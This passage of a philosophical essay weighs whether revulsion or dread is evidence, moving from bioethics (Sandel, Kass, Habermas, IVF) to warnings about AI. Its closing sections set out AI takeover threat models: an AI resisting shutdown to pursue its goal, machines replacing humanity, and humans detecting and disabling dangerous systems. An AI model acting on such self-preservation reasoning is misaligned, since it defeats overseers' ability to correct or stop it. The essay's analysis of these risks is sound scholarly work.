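If Buchanan is right, enhancement wouldn't make people unequal in moral status, but they might believe that it did. Fukuyama's better reply relies on this possibility. Aristocrats were never a different species, yet for centuries they treated their tenants as lesser beings. Fukuyama borrows an image from Thomas Jefferson to ask what would happen to political rights if breeders could produce some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs. A historian who doesn't fear biotechnology could take this worry seriously. It also supports making enhancements available to everyone about as well as it supports banning them.

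### Sandel: gifts and mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), which grew out of a magazine essay of 2004, the American philosopher Sandel allows for nearly everything that worries other critics. He asks the reader to imagine that enhancement is safe, freely chosen and available to all, and still objects:

1. Our talents are not wholly our own doing, and it is good to appreciate them as gifts. (moral claim)
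2. Enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature. (claim about motives)
3. Where that drive prevails, people will lose humility, blame themselves and their parents for more and more, and feel less solidarity with the unlucky. (prediction)
4. So we should resist enhancement, though not medical treatment, which restores natural capacities. (conclusion)

Sandel's least obvious concern is solidarity. People share the costs of illness through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. Sandel thinks the successful would feel even less obligation to others if they could credit their talents to planning instead of luck.

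A religious reader may find premise 1 natural, but critics have asked who is supposed to have given the gift. Sandel answers that we can call a violinist's talent a gift without settling whether God exists. Frances Kamm's 2005 criticism is stronger. She points out that parents may want a healthier or cleverer child simply for the child's good, not out of a desire for mastery, and that an unattractive motive doesn't make an act wrong. A surgeon who operates out of vanity may still be right to operate. Sandel can reply that he is judging a practice and the habits it spreads, not each couple who takes part. But that reply depends heavily on premise 3, which he supports more with examples than with evidence.

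Sandel wrote that genetics had induced "a kind of moral vertigo", and he set out to explain it. Critics could call this rationalisation, since he felt the unease before he had reasons for it. But someone who feels only gratitude for her talents could hold premise 1 as firmly as someone who feels vertigo. Unless one of them has a further argument for it, premise 1 is the kind of bare intuition that debunking threatens most. Premise 2 makes a similar charge against supporters of enhancement, since it attributes their view to a craving for control.

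### The quarrel over the human park

In July 1999 the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave a lecture at Elmau, in Bavaria, whose title translates as *Rules for the Human Park*. He described humanism as a long attempt to tame people through reading, and suggested that new technologies, including genetic ones, might take over the task. According to *Flirting with fascism*, a report in Radical Philosophy that autumn, he gave no details of genetic research and drew his examples from Plato, Nietzsche and Heidegger. He did use the German words for breeding and selection.

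The journalist Thomas Assheuer, in the weekly *Die Zeit*, took Sloterdijk to be asking for an elite of philosophers and scientists to guide humanity's future. Sloterdijk answered with two open letters in the same paper. *Transgenous Philosophy* (van Tuinen, 2011), which favours Sloterdijk, reports that one letter addressed Assheuer as a prime example of journalistic alarmism and the other accused Habermas of organising the attack from behind the scenes. Habermas had published nothing about the lecture, but he had written to journalists about it. He at first denied that his letter existed, but another newspaper later printed a facsimile of it. Sloterdijk declared that critical theory, the school to which Habermas belonged, was dead.

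The philosophers who joined the debate gave reasons that had little to do with dislike of machines. Ernst Tugendhat asked why Sloterdijk had chosen the word "selection", which made him think of the platform at Auschwitz. He was plainly alarmed, but by the word and its history in Germany, and he could have raised the same objection to selecting people by interview. Slavoj Žižek expected gene technology to reproduce existing inequalities in a stricter form. Ronald Dworkin defended genetic engineering and rejected the worry about playing God, and Radical Philosophy objected that he ignored the interests behind the new techniques.

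Sloterdijk has also accused his age of "anti-technological hysteria" (quoted by Dubouclez in *What is the Difference between a School and a Cloud?*). He thinks that tools made our ancestors human, so people do nothing perverse when they use technology to change themselves. In his view, people fail to see this because of an outdated metaphysics that sorts everything into masterful minds and passive things. His diagnosis therefore includes a theoretical mistake as well as an emotion. It raises some difficulty for Habermas, who distinguishes between what has grown and what someone has made. But Habermas objects to choosing the traits of a particular child, which no prehistoric toolmaker did, even if technology has always shaped human beings.

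Sloterdijk and Habermas were closer in practice than their quarrel suggests. In Logos' *Animal Rights, Gene Technology, And Human Breeding*, an interview from soon afterwards, Sloterdijk said that he took "horror theories" as entertainment and called the idea of breeding a superman laughable. He defended preventing the most severe hereditary diseases as an expression of responsibility, which is close to the exception that Habermas allows. He also granted that there would be reason for anxiety if anyone could produce complex human characteristics on purpose, but said this would remain a fable for the foreseeable future. So on that point they disagreed about what would become possible. American companies now sell intelligence scores for embryos to couples who are choosing which one to implant. Choosing among a few embryos is still far from making a person to order, but that prospect seems less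 remote now than it did then.

Habermas's book appeared two years after the quarrel, but it was probably not a continuation of it, because he had already argued against human cloning on similar grounds in 1998.

### The charge in English

James Hughes, an American sociologist and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to exceed present human limits), has complained of Luddite tendencies in bioethics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he calls opponents of enhancement "bioLuddites". Hughes recounts that he at first agreed with Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who had campaigned against genetic engineering since the 1970s. Having shared Rifkin's view may make Hughes's diagnosis better informed. But if he accepted Rifkin's arguments because they seemed good to him, and not because he feared technology, others may accept them now for the same reason.

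Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported in 2001 from a meeting of technology's critics in New York and announced the birth of a global anti-technology movement. The label "anti-technology" was hardly an insult to some of those present, and one speaker, Kirkpatrick Sale, called himself a neo-Luddite. But the label fits Fukuyama badly, because he wanted regulators to allow medical biotechnology. When Fukuyama named transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas in 2004, Bailey answered that it expressed humanity's "most daring, courageous, imaginative, and idealistic aspirations". Bailey was praising the temperament of transhumanists and did not address Fukuyama's argument about equality.

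In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), the British philosopher John Harris points out that we already try to make children cleverer and healthier through schooling and vaccination, and asks why the same goals become wrong when the means are genetic. Habermas and Sandel both need to show a difference, and both have tried. Harris's version of the technophobia charge is that some opponents rely on feeling instead of argument. He mocked reliance on gut reactions as "olfactory moral philosophy", and his targets included Leon Kass's appeal to repugnance at human cloning. The charge may be fair to a critic who offers only a reaction, but Habermas offers substantial arguments.

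Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Suuronen quotes, observes that right-wing religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists have united against the genetic modification of humans. A shared emotion or several separate objections could equally well explain why groups with so little in common agree on this.

### Hacking: weak arguments and great caution

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking borrowed Lewis's title for a 2009 essay, *The Abolition of Man*. He calls books of this kind jeremiads, after the prophet Jeremiah, who foretold the ruin of Jerusalem. He finds their arguments weak and the dystopias that go with them improbable. Unlike the people who allege technophobia, who dismiss the whole genre, he holds that the jeremiads, taken together, support great caution.

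Several weak arguments can add up to a strong reason. Suppose that four arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, which is enough to justify going slowly when the possible loss is permanent. If all four depend on the same intuition, however, they are either all sound or all unsound, and the chance stays at 5 per cent.

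The charge of technophobia, if true, would weaken Hacking's conclusion, even though he already thinks the arguments are poor. If all four authors were expressing the same dread, their warnings together would give us little more than one of them would. But their premises suggest at least some independence. Lewis worries about rulers without values, Habermas about a child's relation to her parents, Fukuyama about political equality and Sandel about gratitude. A Christian, a left-wing critical theorist and a defender of liberal democracy also bring rather different prejudices to the subject. They may still share an underlying unease, in which case their warnings would count for more than one independent warning but less than four.

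Most of the dire warnings also go beyond caution. Caution would justify small trials, long follow-up and a readiness to stop, but not a permanent ban on something because it violates human nature.

### Embryo editing in 2025

The technology was hypothetical for most of this history. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both say they aim to prevent serious inherited disease. Neither Habermas nor Sandel objects in principle to that aim, though Habermas doubted that the distinction between treatment and enhancement would be maintained.

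In May of that year, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants can inherit. Their reasons were mainly about safety. An editing tool may cut DNA in the wrong place, or alter only some of an embryo's cells, and future generations could inherit the mistake. They argued that the procedure cannot yet be made safe and probably will not be within a decade.

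The label "technophobic" fits these organisations poorly, because their members develop gene therapies for living patients. They may be biased in another way, since the industry has a commercial interest in keeping its distance from embryo editing. A scandal over damaged babies could turn the public and regulators against all gene therapy. Whatever the organisations' motives, other laboratories can check how often the tools cut in the wrong place.

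The ten-year limit also distinguishes the call from the older arguments. Editing tools may improve greatly in ten years, but a designed child's relation to her parents would be the same in 2035 as it is now. If trials in animals and discarded embryos show that errors have become very rare, the moratorium will lose its main justification. Sandel's objection to enhancement would still apply, because he assumed that the procedure was safe.

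## Can repugnance or dread count as evidence?

Most writers who oppose genetic enhancement deny that their arguments rest on feeling. The American bioethicist Leon Kass thinks that arguments on some questions should. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) called for a ban on cloning human beings. The first version of the essay appeared in June 1997, a few months after the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep.

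Kass grants that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But he holds that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument that matches our horror at father-daughter incest, even with consent, or at sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder. In his view, the lack of such an argument doesn't make the horror suspect, and if anything we distrust a person who thinks that the genetic risks of inbreeding are all that is wrong with incest.

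These examples show at most that a feeling can be right before anybody has justified it. Kass also has to show that revulsion at cloning is such a feeling, but he mostly asserts it. He writes that we sense "the violation of things that we rightfully hold dear", but his opponents dispute whether we hold them dear rightfully. Some of the examples don't help him either. According to *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of university teaching notes, the horror of rape and murder seems easy to explain. Both do terrible harm to someone who has not consented. Incest between adults and eating the dead are better examples for Kass, because the harm is harder to identify.

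Kass goes further and calls widespread revulsion prima facie evidence of a violation, which puts the whole burden of argument on those who would dismiss it. This rule would have given the wrong result in the past. In 1958, Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people. By 2021, 94 per cent did. Many of those who disapproved in 1958 would have described their feeling much as Kass describes his, and under his rule the couples would have had to prove their case against it. Kass therefore needs something other than the strength of the feeling to tell the crucial cases from the others.

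He does offer reasons, though he thinks they capture only part of the wisdom of repugnance. He argues that a cloned child would have a genotype that somebody has already lived with, and that her parents would keep comparing her with the original. Cloning would also turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give the people who choose a child's genes a despotic power over her. A reader who feels no revulsion can weigh all of these reasons. If they are good enough to support a ban, the revulsion isn't needed. Otherwise the case for a ban depends partly on the revulsion, and it matters a great deal whether that feeling is reliable.

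Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, is more tentative about whether the moral vertigo he describes points to a real moral problem. He imagines genetically altered athletes lifting cars, and asks whether they trouble us because the spectacle is bizarre or because something is ethically wrong. He then considers and rejects several explanations. He argues that unfairness can't be the problem, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. He rejects the appeal to autonomy for the same reason Habermas's liberal critics do.

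Sandel rejects one reason after another while his conclusion stays the same. From outside, this looks like technophobia, but he does it openly, and a doctor looking for the cause of a pain also rules out one diagnosis after another. The doctor must be prepared to find that nothing is wrong. Sandel raises that possibility, but he never says what would have led him to accept it.

### Can the reasons be found?

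The British philosopher Mary Midgley made a more modest case for the "yuk factor". In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argued that repugnance sometimes has legitimate objections behind it, which people can spell out in time and then accept or reject. She thought it a mistake to set reason against feeling, because feelings contain thoughts we may not have worked out yet. She admitted that disgust may come from unfamiliarity or a chance association, as a horror of cats does.

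Her best example is cruelty. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at judicial torture, which most people of the time took for granted. Others listened because the feeling was so strong, and over the next two centuries reformers developed arguments to support it. Montaigne's readers would have been wrong to ignore his disgust until he had a theory to justify it. But his disgust also had an obvious object, a person in agony, and anyone who doubted him could see the suffering for themselves.

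Midgley thought the disgust at genetic engineering contained an objection to treating species as infinitely malleable. She criticised "algeny", a word the geneticist Joshua Lederberg coined on the model of "alchemy" for the idea that living things are only stages on a continuum and that we can turn any of them into another. The philosopher Stella Gonzalez-Arnal replied that, according to current evolutionary theory, chimeras (organisms that combine material from different species) aren't unnatural. She thinks the disgust they arouse is probably not moral. In her view, it comes from old prejudices, resists reasoning and resembles magical thinking, so we should leave it out of our moral judgements.

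Part of her case is that disgust at things with no moral significance affects moral judgement. Psychologists have reported, for example, that people judge more harshly in a foul-smelling room. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments in 2015, they found only a small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Gonzalez-Arnal's point about biology doesn't depend on these experiments. If the disgust involves the thought that species have fixed boundaries, and they don't, then the disgust involves a mistake. Midgley's method can show that disgust is mistaken as well as vindicate it, which is a point in the method's favour.

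Engineers often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that this leaves out morally important features of the risk, such as whether people have agreed to it and who benefits, and that emotions help us notice them. Suppose that a mountaineering club and a chemical plant each cause one death a year. The people who live beside the plant may be angry even though the climbers aren't, and their anger is a response to a real difference, since nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead us about risks, but thinks that other emotions, such as sympathy for people on the other side, can help correct them.

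The residents' anger is little evidence of whether the plant will explode, so Roeser's argument supports treating feeling mainly as a guide to the moral character of a risk. Someone who feels dread at the thought of a company building a dangerous AI system may be noticing that the company is gambling with other people's lives, but her dread would be a poor way to estimate the odds of disaster.

### Is there a duty to be afraid?

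Kass admired the philosopher Hans Jonas, an earlier opponent of cloning. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", a way of using fear to discover what matters. He thought that we know what we don't want much sooner than we know what we want, so moral philosophy should consult our fears before our wishes "to learn what we really cherish" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). A woman may learn how much she values her hearing only when a doctor warns her that she might lose it. Similarly, a reader appalled by a story about people who never grieve may discover that she values being able to grieve.

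This seems right, but the reader learns from it only something about her own values. She doesn't learn whether a drug company is about to abolish grief, or whether she is right to value grief. Jonas knew that he needed more, and called the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, but certainly not the last. As Franzini Tibaldeo stresses, Jonas based our duty to preserve humanity on a theory about the value of life, not on fear.

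Jonas also proposed that where the stakes are high enough, we should give a bad prognosis priority over a good one. A person may gamble with her own fortune, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of mankind, because without people there would be no responsibility in the world. Jonas wanted fear to produce action and warned against letting it paralyse people. He thought some periods need hope and daring more than caution, but that ours isn't one of them.

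Jonas's rule gives clear guidance only when only one option is dangerous. Suppose that research on altered viruses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills everyone, while giving it up leaves a 2 in 1,000 chance that a natural virus does so because nobody has developed a vaccine. Both choices then have a bad prognosis, so the rule forbids both. To choose, we have to compare the probabilities, which the rule was meant to let us avoid. Jonas could answer that the second figure ought to be much lower, because human beings have survived natural viruses for a very long time. That may well be true, but this answer also depends on estimating probabilities.

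Like Bodelier, Jonas saw that what a warning predicts may not happen because people heed the warning. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as saying that it would be "the height of injustice" to deride the alarmists afterwards. But this defence would protect a baseless warning equally well, unless we can find out what people did in response and whether it made a difference.

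Günther Anders, who called his age blind to the apocalypse, thought people were not afraid enough. He argued that we can now make far more than we can imagine. We can picture and mourn one person's death, but a million deaths mean hardly anything more to us, even though we can build the bomb that would cause them. He concluded that we have a duty to stretch our imagination until our fear fits the danger, and to frighten our neighbours as well. He wanted people to fear for the generations to come, and he wanted that fear to send them into the streets rather than into a shelter.

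If Anders is right that our feelings fall far short of our powers, then our calm about a technology is no evidence that it is safe. But his argument also implies that fear is poor evidence of danger. He asks us to work up our fear because we already have good grounds for thinking the danger is real. We had such grounds for the hydrogen bomb, because physicists had measured what it could do. Someone who cultivates dread of a technology because she believes it will end humanity can't then cite that dread as further evidence that it will.

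### Where intuitions go wrong

Roache and Clarke give the fullest reply to Kass in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance*. They first concede that moral intuitions are often reliable, sometimes more so than deliberate reasoning, and that we might be unable to form any moral beliefs without them. They reject the philosopher Peter Singer's proposal to give intuitions no weight. They also point out that the analytic philosophers Kass complains about use intuitions constantly, testing them against principles and revising whichever seems less secure.

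An intuition that evolved for one situation can mislead us in another. Roache and Clarke list some warning signs, including that an intuition conflicts with our other beliefs, that it is hard to state or defend, and that it concerns something outside everyday life. Unease about enhancement shows at least two of them. Kass could object that being hard to state shouldn't count against an intuition, because he believes our deepest moral knowledge is hard to state. But hardly anyone has met an enhanced person, so he can't say that our intuitions about them come from experience.

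They also name two biases that could inflate the fear of a bad outcome. Under the availability heuristic, we judge an event to be likely because examples come easily to mind. *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that manufactures contented people, comes to mind easily. A Google search for the phrase on 28 June 2007 returned about 21,300,000 results, but few people had heard of any story in which enhanced and unenhanced people live happily together. Under the affect heuristic, we judge an outcome to be likelier because we dislike it.

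These biases would affect forecasts, but they can't so easily explain Kass's belief that cloning would be wrong even if it went well, since he isn't estimating how likely anything is. The affect heuristic also works in the other direction, so someone thrilled by the idea of enhancement will probably underestimate its risks. Supporters also rely on bare feeling. In *The Amorality of Preference*, the transhumanist Jackson (2008) complains that his opponents refuse to examine their intuitions, but admits that people on his own side often make the same error by treating personal preferences as beyond question.

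Roache and Clarke also make a political argument. Western governments usually need evidence of harm to others before they forbid something, so if bioconservatives only report their intuitions, they will persuade nobody who doesn't share them, and enhancement will become legal by default. Yuval Levin, a conservative writer sympathetic to Kass, explains why bioconservatives may hesitate to argue. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, he describes the sentiments behind our taboos as wise but inexplicit, and admits that they are "not always reliable". In a passage Roache and Clarke quote, he says that a taboo that has to be defended in public gradually stops being a taboo. Even so, Levin concludes that conservatives have to join the argument. A bioconservative who kept silent could still be right about enhancement, but other people would have no way to find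 out.

### Keeping the verdict when the reasons are gone

Roache and Clarke suggest that our horror of incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, and note that people still condemn it when no child could result. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy studied such reactions in 2000, in an influential paper that was never formally published. They told about thirty students a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. The pair use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a laboratory worker cooks and eats a piece of a corpse that was due to be cremated.

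Most of the students said Julie and Mark had done wrong. When they mentioned deformed babies or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the pair had used contraception and that there had been no emotional damage. Many gave up one reason after another but didn't change their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong and couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as a sign that people usually judge by intuition first and look for reasons afterwards.

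Other researchers doubt that the students had run out of reasons. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that most of their participants didn't believe the incest would be harmless, even though the story said it was. Once the researchers excluded these people and those who appealed to a moral norm, hardly anyone was truly dumbfounded. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined a brother and sister who play Russian roulette and come to no harm. We would still say that they did wrong, because they didn't know how it would end, and the same goes for Julie and Mark. However, Cillian McHugh and colleagues found in 2017 that some people will choose the answer that the act is wrong but they can't think of a reason, though how many do so depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

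This makes it harder to infer technophobia when a critic's reasons change but her conclusion doesn't. If people do the same when judging incest and cannibalism, the pattern is fairly common in moral judgement and doesn't point to a fear of technology in particular. It may still show that the reasons she gives aren't why she holds her view.

The objection made by Royzman and colleagues also applies here. Suppose a critic asks an opponent of embryo editing whether she would still object if it were perfectly safe. If she says yes, she may be dumbfounded, or she may not believe that it will ever be perfectly safe. The critic should find out whether she accepts the assumption of safety before concluding that safety was never her reason.

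### Kass and the test-tube baby

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a rare case in which a warning can be compared with what followed. Doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. In 1971, before any child had been born this way, Kass asked in the title of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article whether the technique would mean unethical experiments on the unborn. He published a longer essay, *Making Babies*, in 1972.

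His main objection was safety. Nobody could rule out that handling an embryo in the laboratory would damage the child, and the child couldn't agree to take the risk. Doctors could find out only by trying, which he argued would be unethical. He used the same argument against cloning in 1998, with better evidence, since the makers of Dolly had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb.

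Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in England in July 1978, and more than ten million others have been born since. On average they are born earlier and smaller than other children, partly because doctors used to implant several embryos at once, which led to many twins. In a 2012 study of births in South Australia, Michael Davies and colleagues reported that 8.3 per cent of children from assisted conception had a birth defect, against 5.8 per cent of other children. After adjusting for the parents' age and other factors, they found no statistically significant excess for ordinary IVF, but the excess remained significant where doctors had injected a single sperm into the egg. The psychologist Susan Golombok, who followed IVF families for many years, found the children about as well adjusted as others and their parents at least as affectionate.

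The severe damage Kass feared didn't occur, though there were smaller risks that only large studies could detect. The good outcome doesn't quite refute his argument, for the reason Railton's example shows. The doctors in 1978 didn't know the child would be healthy, and a good result doesn't justify a risk that was unjustified when they took it. Whether the risk was justified depends on how good the evidence from animals was at the time. Kass's principle would also have ruled out many other medical firsts involving children too young to consent.

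Kass also warned that the new techniques would weaken "the justification and support which biological parenthood gives to the monogamous marriage". Marriage has declined in many countries since then, but he also blames the contraceptive pill, easier divorce and the sexual revolution, and it would be hard to find any separate effect of IVF. Many couples use IVF precisely because they want a child who is biologically their own. Kass also expected one technique to lead to another, and he was largely right. Surrogate pregnancy, embryo donation and embryo screening all followed, though people disagree about whether that is bad.

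No study could settle Leon Kass's remaining objection. In 1998 he still held that separating procreation from sex, love and intimacy is "inherently dehumanizing, no matter how good the product". He had made a similar objection in 1967, before there were any IVF children to study, when he wrote in a letter to the *Washington Post* about cloning that programmed reproduction would dehumanise man. By 1979 he had softened his opposition to IVF for married couples who used their own eggs and sperm. His record on IVF therefore fits the picture of a technophobe rather badly. But if an act can dehumanise people without changing how they live, feel or treat one another, it isn't clear what the word means. The parents and children ought to be well placed to notice dehumanisation, and they mostly don't seem to have done so.

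### When is a feeling informative?

A feeling is evidence of a danger only if it would probably have been weaker had the danger been smaller. Kass's revulsion at cloning fails this test for medical risk, because by his own account he would feel it about a healthy clone too. It might still be evidence of some other wrong, such as treating a child as a product. If so, it should be stronger when parents clone a basketball star than when an infertile couple turn to cloning because they see no other way to have a child. If the two cases repel someone equally, her revulsion probably isn't a response to that wrong.

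An informative feeling should also survive familiarity. Kass and Levin both quote Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, and they take fading repugnance as a sign of corruption. Sometimes it is, as when a prison guard stops noticing the screams. But if we treat repugnance as wisdom when it lasts and as corruption when it fades, nothing could count against it. It helps to ask how the feeling faded. The guard has learned nothing new about pain, whereas people who lost their horror of test-tube babies had often met people conceived that way. We can't apply this test to human extinction, because nobody can get used to it, but we can ask whether people who handle the most dangerous viruses every day still fear them.

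Finally, we should be able to support the feeling with reasons that someone who doesn't share it could weigh. A failure to find such reasons matters more the longer people have looked. Montaigne's contemporaries had hardly begun to think about cruelty, so it would have been premature to dismiss his disgust because no theory supported it. Philosophers have been looking for reasons against human cloning since the 1960s. They have found some worth answering, about risk to the child and her independence from the people who made her. After such a long search, any revulsion that these reasons don't explain deserves much less weight than Kass gives it.

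## Which warnings about AI are called technophobic?

In April 2000, *Wired*, a magazine that had spent years celebrating digital technology, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics could make human beings extinct. He treated them as one problem because the products of all three, unlike bombs, could copy themselves.

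Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants. Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge, so a small group could use them, and the damage would multiply as their products copied themselves. His main fear about genetic engineering was an artificial plague. He also feared that nanotechnology could produce tiny machines that spread like pollen and crowd out living things, and that robotics could produce a species of intelligent machines that build improved versions of themselves and replace us. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

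Of Joy's three examples of self-replication, only an engineered plague needs no breakthrough, because viruses already copy themselves. He thought molecular machines able to build almost anything were quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has made one. Robots that build robots without human help don't exist either.

Joy expected people to call him a Luddite. After describing his work on the Unix operating system, microprocessors and the Java programming language, he wrote that he trusted it was clear he wasn't one. He had also made the charge more likely by quoting at length a passage about people becoming dependent on machines. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski a murderer and a Luddite,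 but added that saying so "does not dismiss his argument". He began showing friends the passage and watching them discover who had written it. A friend who found it persuasive until he learned the author's name would have gained no new evidence about machines. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that some people had seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was self-replication.

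By his own account, Joy's worry about nanotechnology changed with the evidence. He raised its ethical problems at a conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that it might never work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other projects. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he returned to the subject in alarm. A person who feared technology as such would hardly have set the subject aside for ten years. Joy may still have been too quick to believe the 1999 claim.

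### Tunnel vision

Brown and Duguid (2000) answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid was a researcher at Berkeley. They described Joy as "no luddite" and blamed his gloom on tunnel vision. They thought he saw where the technology was heading but overlooked the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would redirect it.

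Brown and Duguid compared Joy with the futurists of the 1950s, who expected every home to have its own nuclear generator, and with the pessimists of that time, who expected nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed nuclear technology down. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier. Consumers had since boycotted the food, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. The pair also complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first few as trivial. Joy had cited a short protein fragment that helps to copy itself, which is a very long way from a robot species.

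But many of the people who slowed nuclear power were alarmed. If Brown and Duguid's readers had concluded that society would take care of the problem, fewer of them would have joined the movements meant to address it. Brown and Duguid came close to admitting this when they wrote that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted, and that Joy might do the same. They added that all three had thought little about how to respond to the alarm. This is unfair to Joy, who discussed inspections, a code of conduct for scientists and protection of trade secrets. The precedent he chose, America's decision to give up biological weapons, is easier to criticise. That decision led to the treaty of 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

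Part of their answer is now out of date. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. They also joked that machines would be no threat until they could enter a debate or survive a committee meeting, but AI systems can now debate quite well. Their point about social forces doesn't depend on what machines can do, though it assumes that people have time to react.

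In a longer reply in *The Invisible Future*, Brown and Duguid remarked that if Luddites had come to support Joy, that was "a different matter". They thus distinguished an author's motives from his audience's, which later critics of AI warnings have often failed to do.

### What if the machines replace us as planned?

Joy feared an accident or an attack. The political scientist Charles Rubin asked what would be good about the result even if everything went to plan. His *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) responds to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to people copying their minds into machines. Moravec expected biological humanity to die out and was content with that.

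Rubin argues that the promised benefits, such as freedom from illness and death, appeal to us because we have human bodies and human desires. A being with no body, new senses and a vastly larger memory would want other things. The people Moravec and Kurzweil promise these benefits to would therefore not exist to enjoy them, and we have no grounds for calling the machines' world better than ours. He imagines one of our remote lemur-like ancestors brought into the present, where it would feel only terror and confusion.

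Rubin says the closest comparison to a person and her machine copy is an adult and the baby she once was, whom she can't remember being. This causes some trouble for him, because hardly anybody thinks the baby died when the adult appeared, and most parents want their children to grow up. He could answer that children grow into a kind of life their parents already know, whereas nobody knows what life is like for a disembodied mind.

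This argument is about lost humanity, and it would hold even if the machines were friendly. Rubin did not propose limiting the power of computers, because he thought that approach unpromising, and he accepted artificial body parts. Moravec is also relevant to the charge of technophobia, because he predicted that machines would replace us, one of the most extreme predictions, and welcomed it. His example shows that someone can believe this without fearing technology, though he may have believed it because he hoped for it.

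### The argument in two premises

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, reduce the case for an existential threat from AI to two premises in *AI Survival Stories*:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. The term doesn't cover a future in which AI systems govern us but leave us a good deal of personal freedom.

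Cappelen and his colleagues support the first premise by pointing to recent progress and to the talent and money that companies are putting into AI. Once AI systems are about as good as people at AI research, they could also help build better systems, which would speed up progress. The main objection is that progress may stop. Intelligence may also not be a single quantity that can keep rising, since a machine can improve at one ability, such as learning, planning or creativity, without improving at the others. But the argument requires only systems with enough of the relevant abilities to threaten us, and Cappelen and his colleagues think that roughly human-level systems might be enough.

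The second premise takes longer to defend. It is hard to state exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. A system can also achieve nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. An AI whose only goal is to keep a river clean can't do so once it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. If it is much better than we are at planning and persuasion, it may succeed.

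Critics of this premise say that designers can give a system goals that make it accept being switched off, or can notice a dangerous system in time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, examines whether the leading accounts of why an AI might resist being turned off support the claim that shutting it down would be catastrophically difficult. It suggests that a clearer view of the problem may undermine traditional arguments that AI poses an existential risk. But it also finds that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", a loss of usefulness that developers may not want to accept.

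Cappelen and his colleagues then ask how humanity could survive. They find four main ways, each with its own difficulty:

| How humanity survives | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI | First | Rapid progress, with much talent and money behind it |
| Humanity bans it | First | Everyone has to agree, and each gains by carrying on |
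| The AI's goals lead it to spare us | Second | It may compete with us for resources and resist our control |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each chance is 50 per cent, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each is 90 per cent, it is about 66 per cent. For the result to be 1 per cent, each would have to be about 32 per cent. The chances are conditional because one cause can produce several failures. Commercial competition, for instance, may both prevent a ban and lead companies to cut their testing short.

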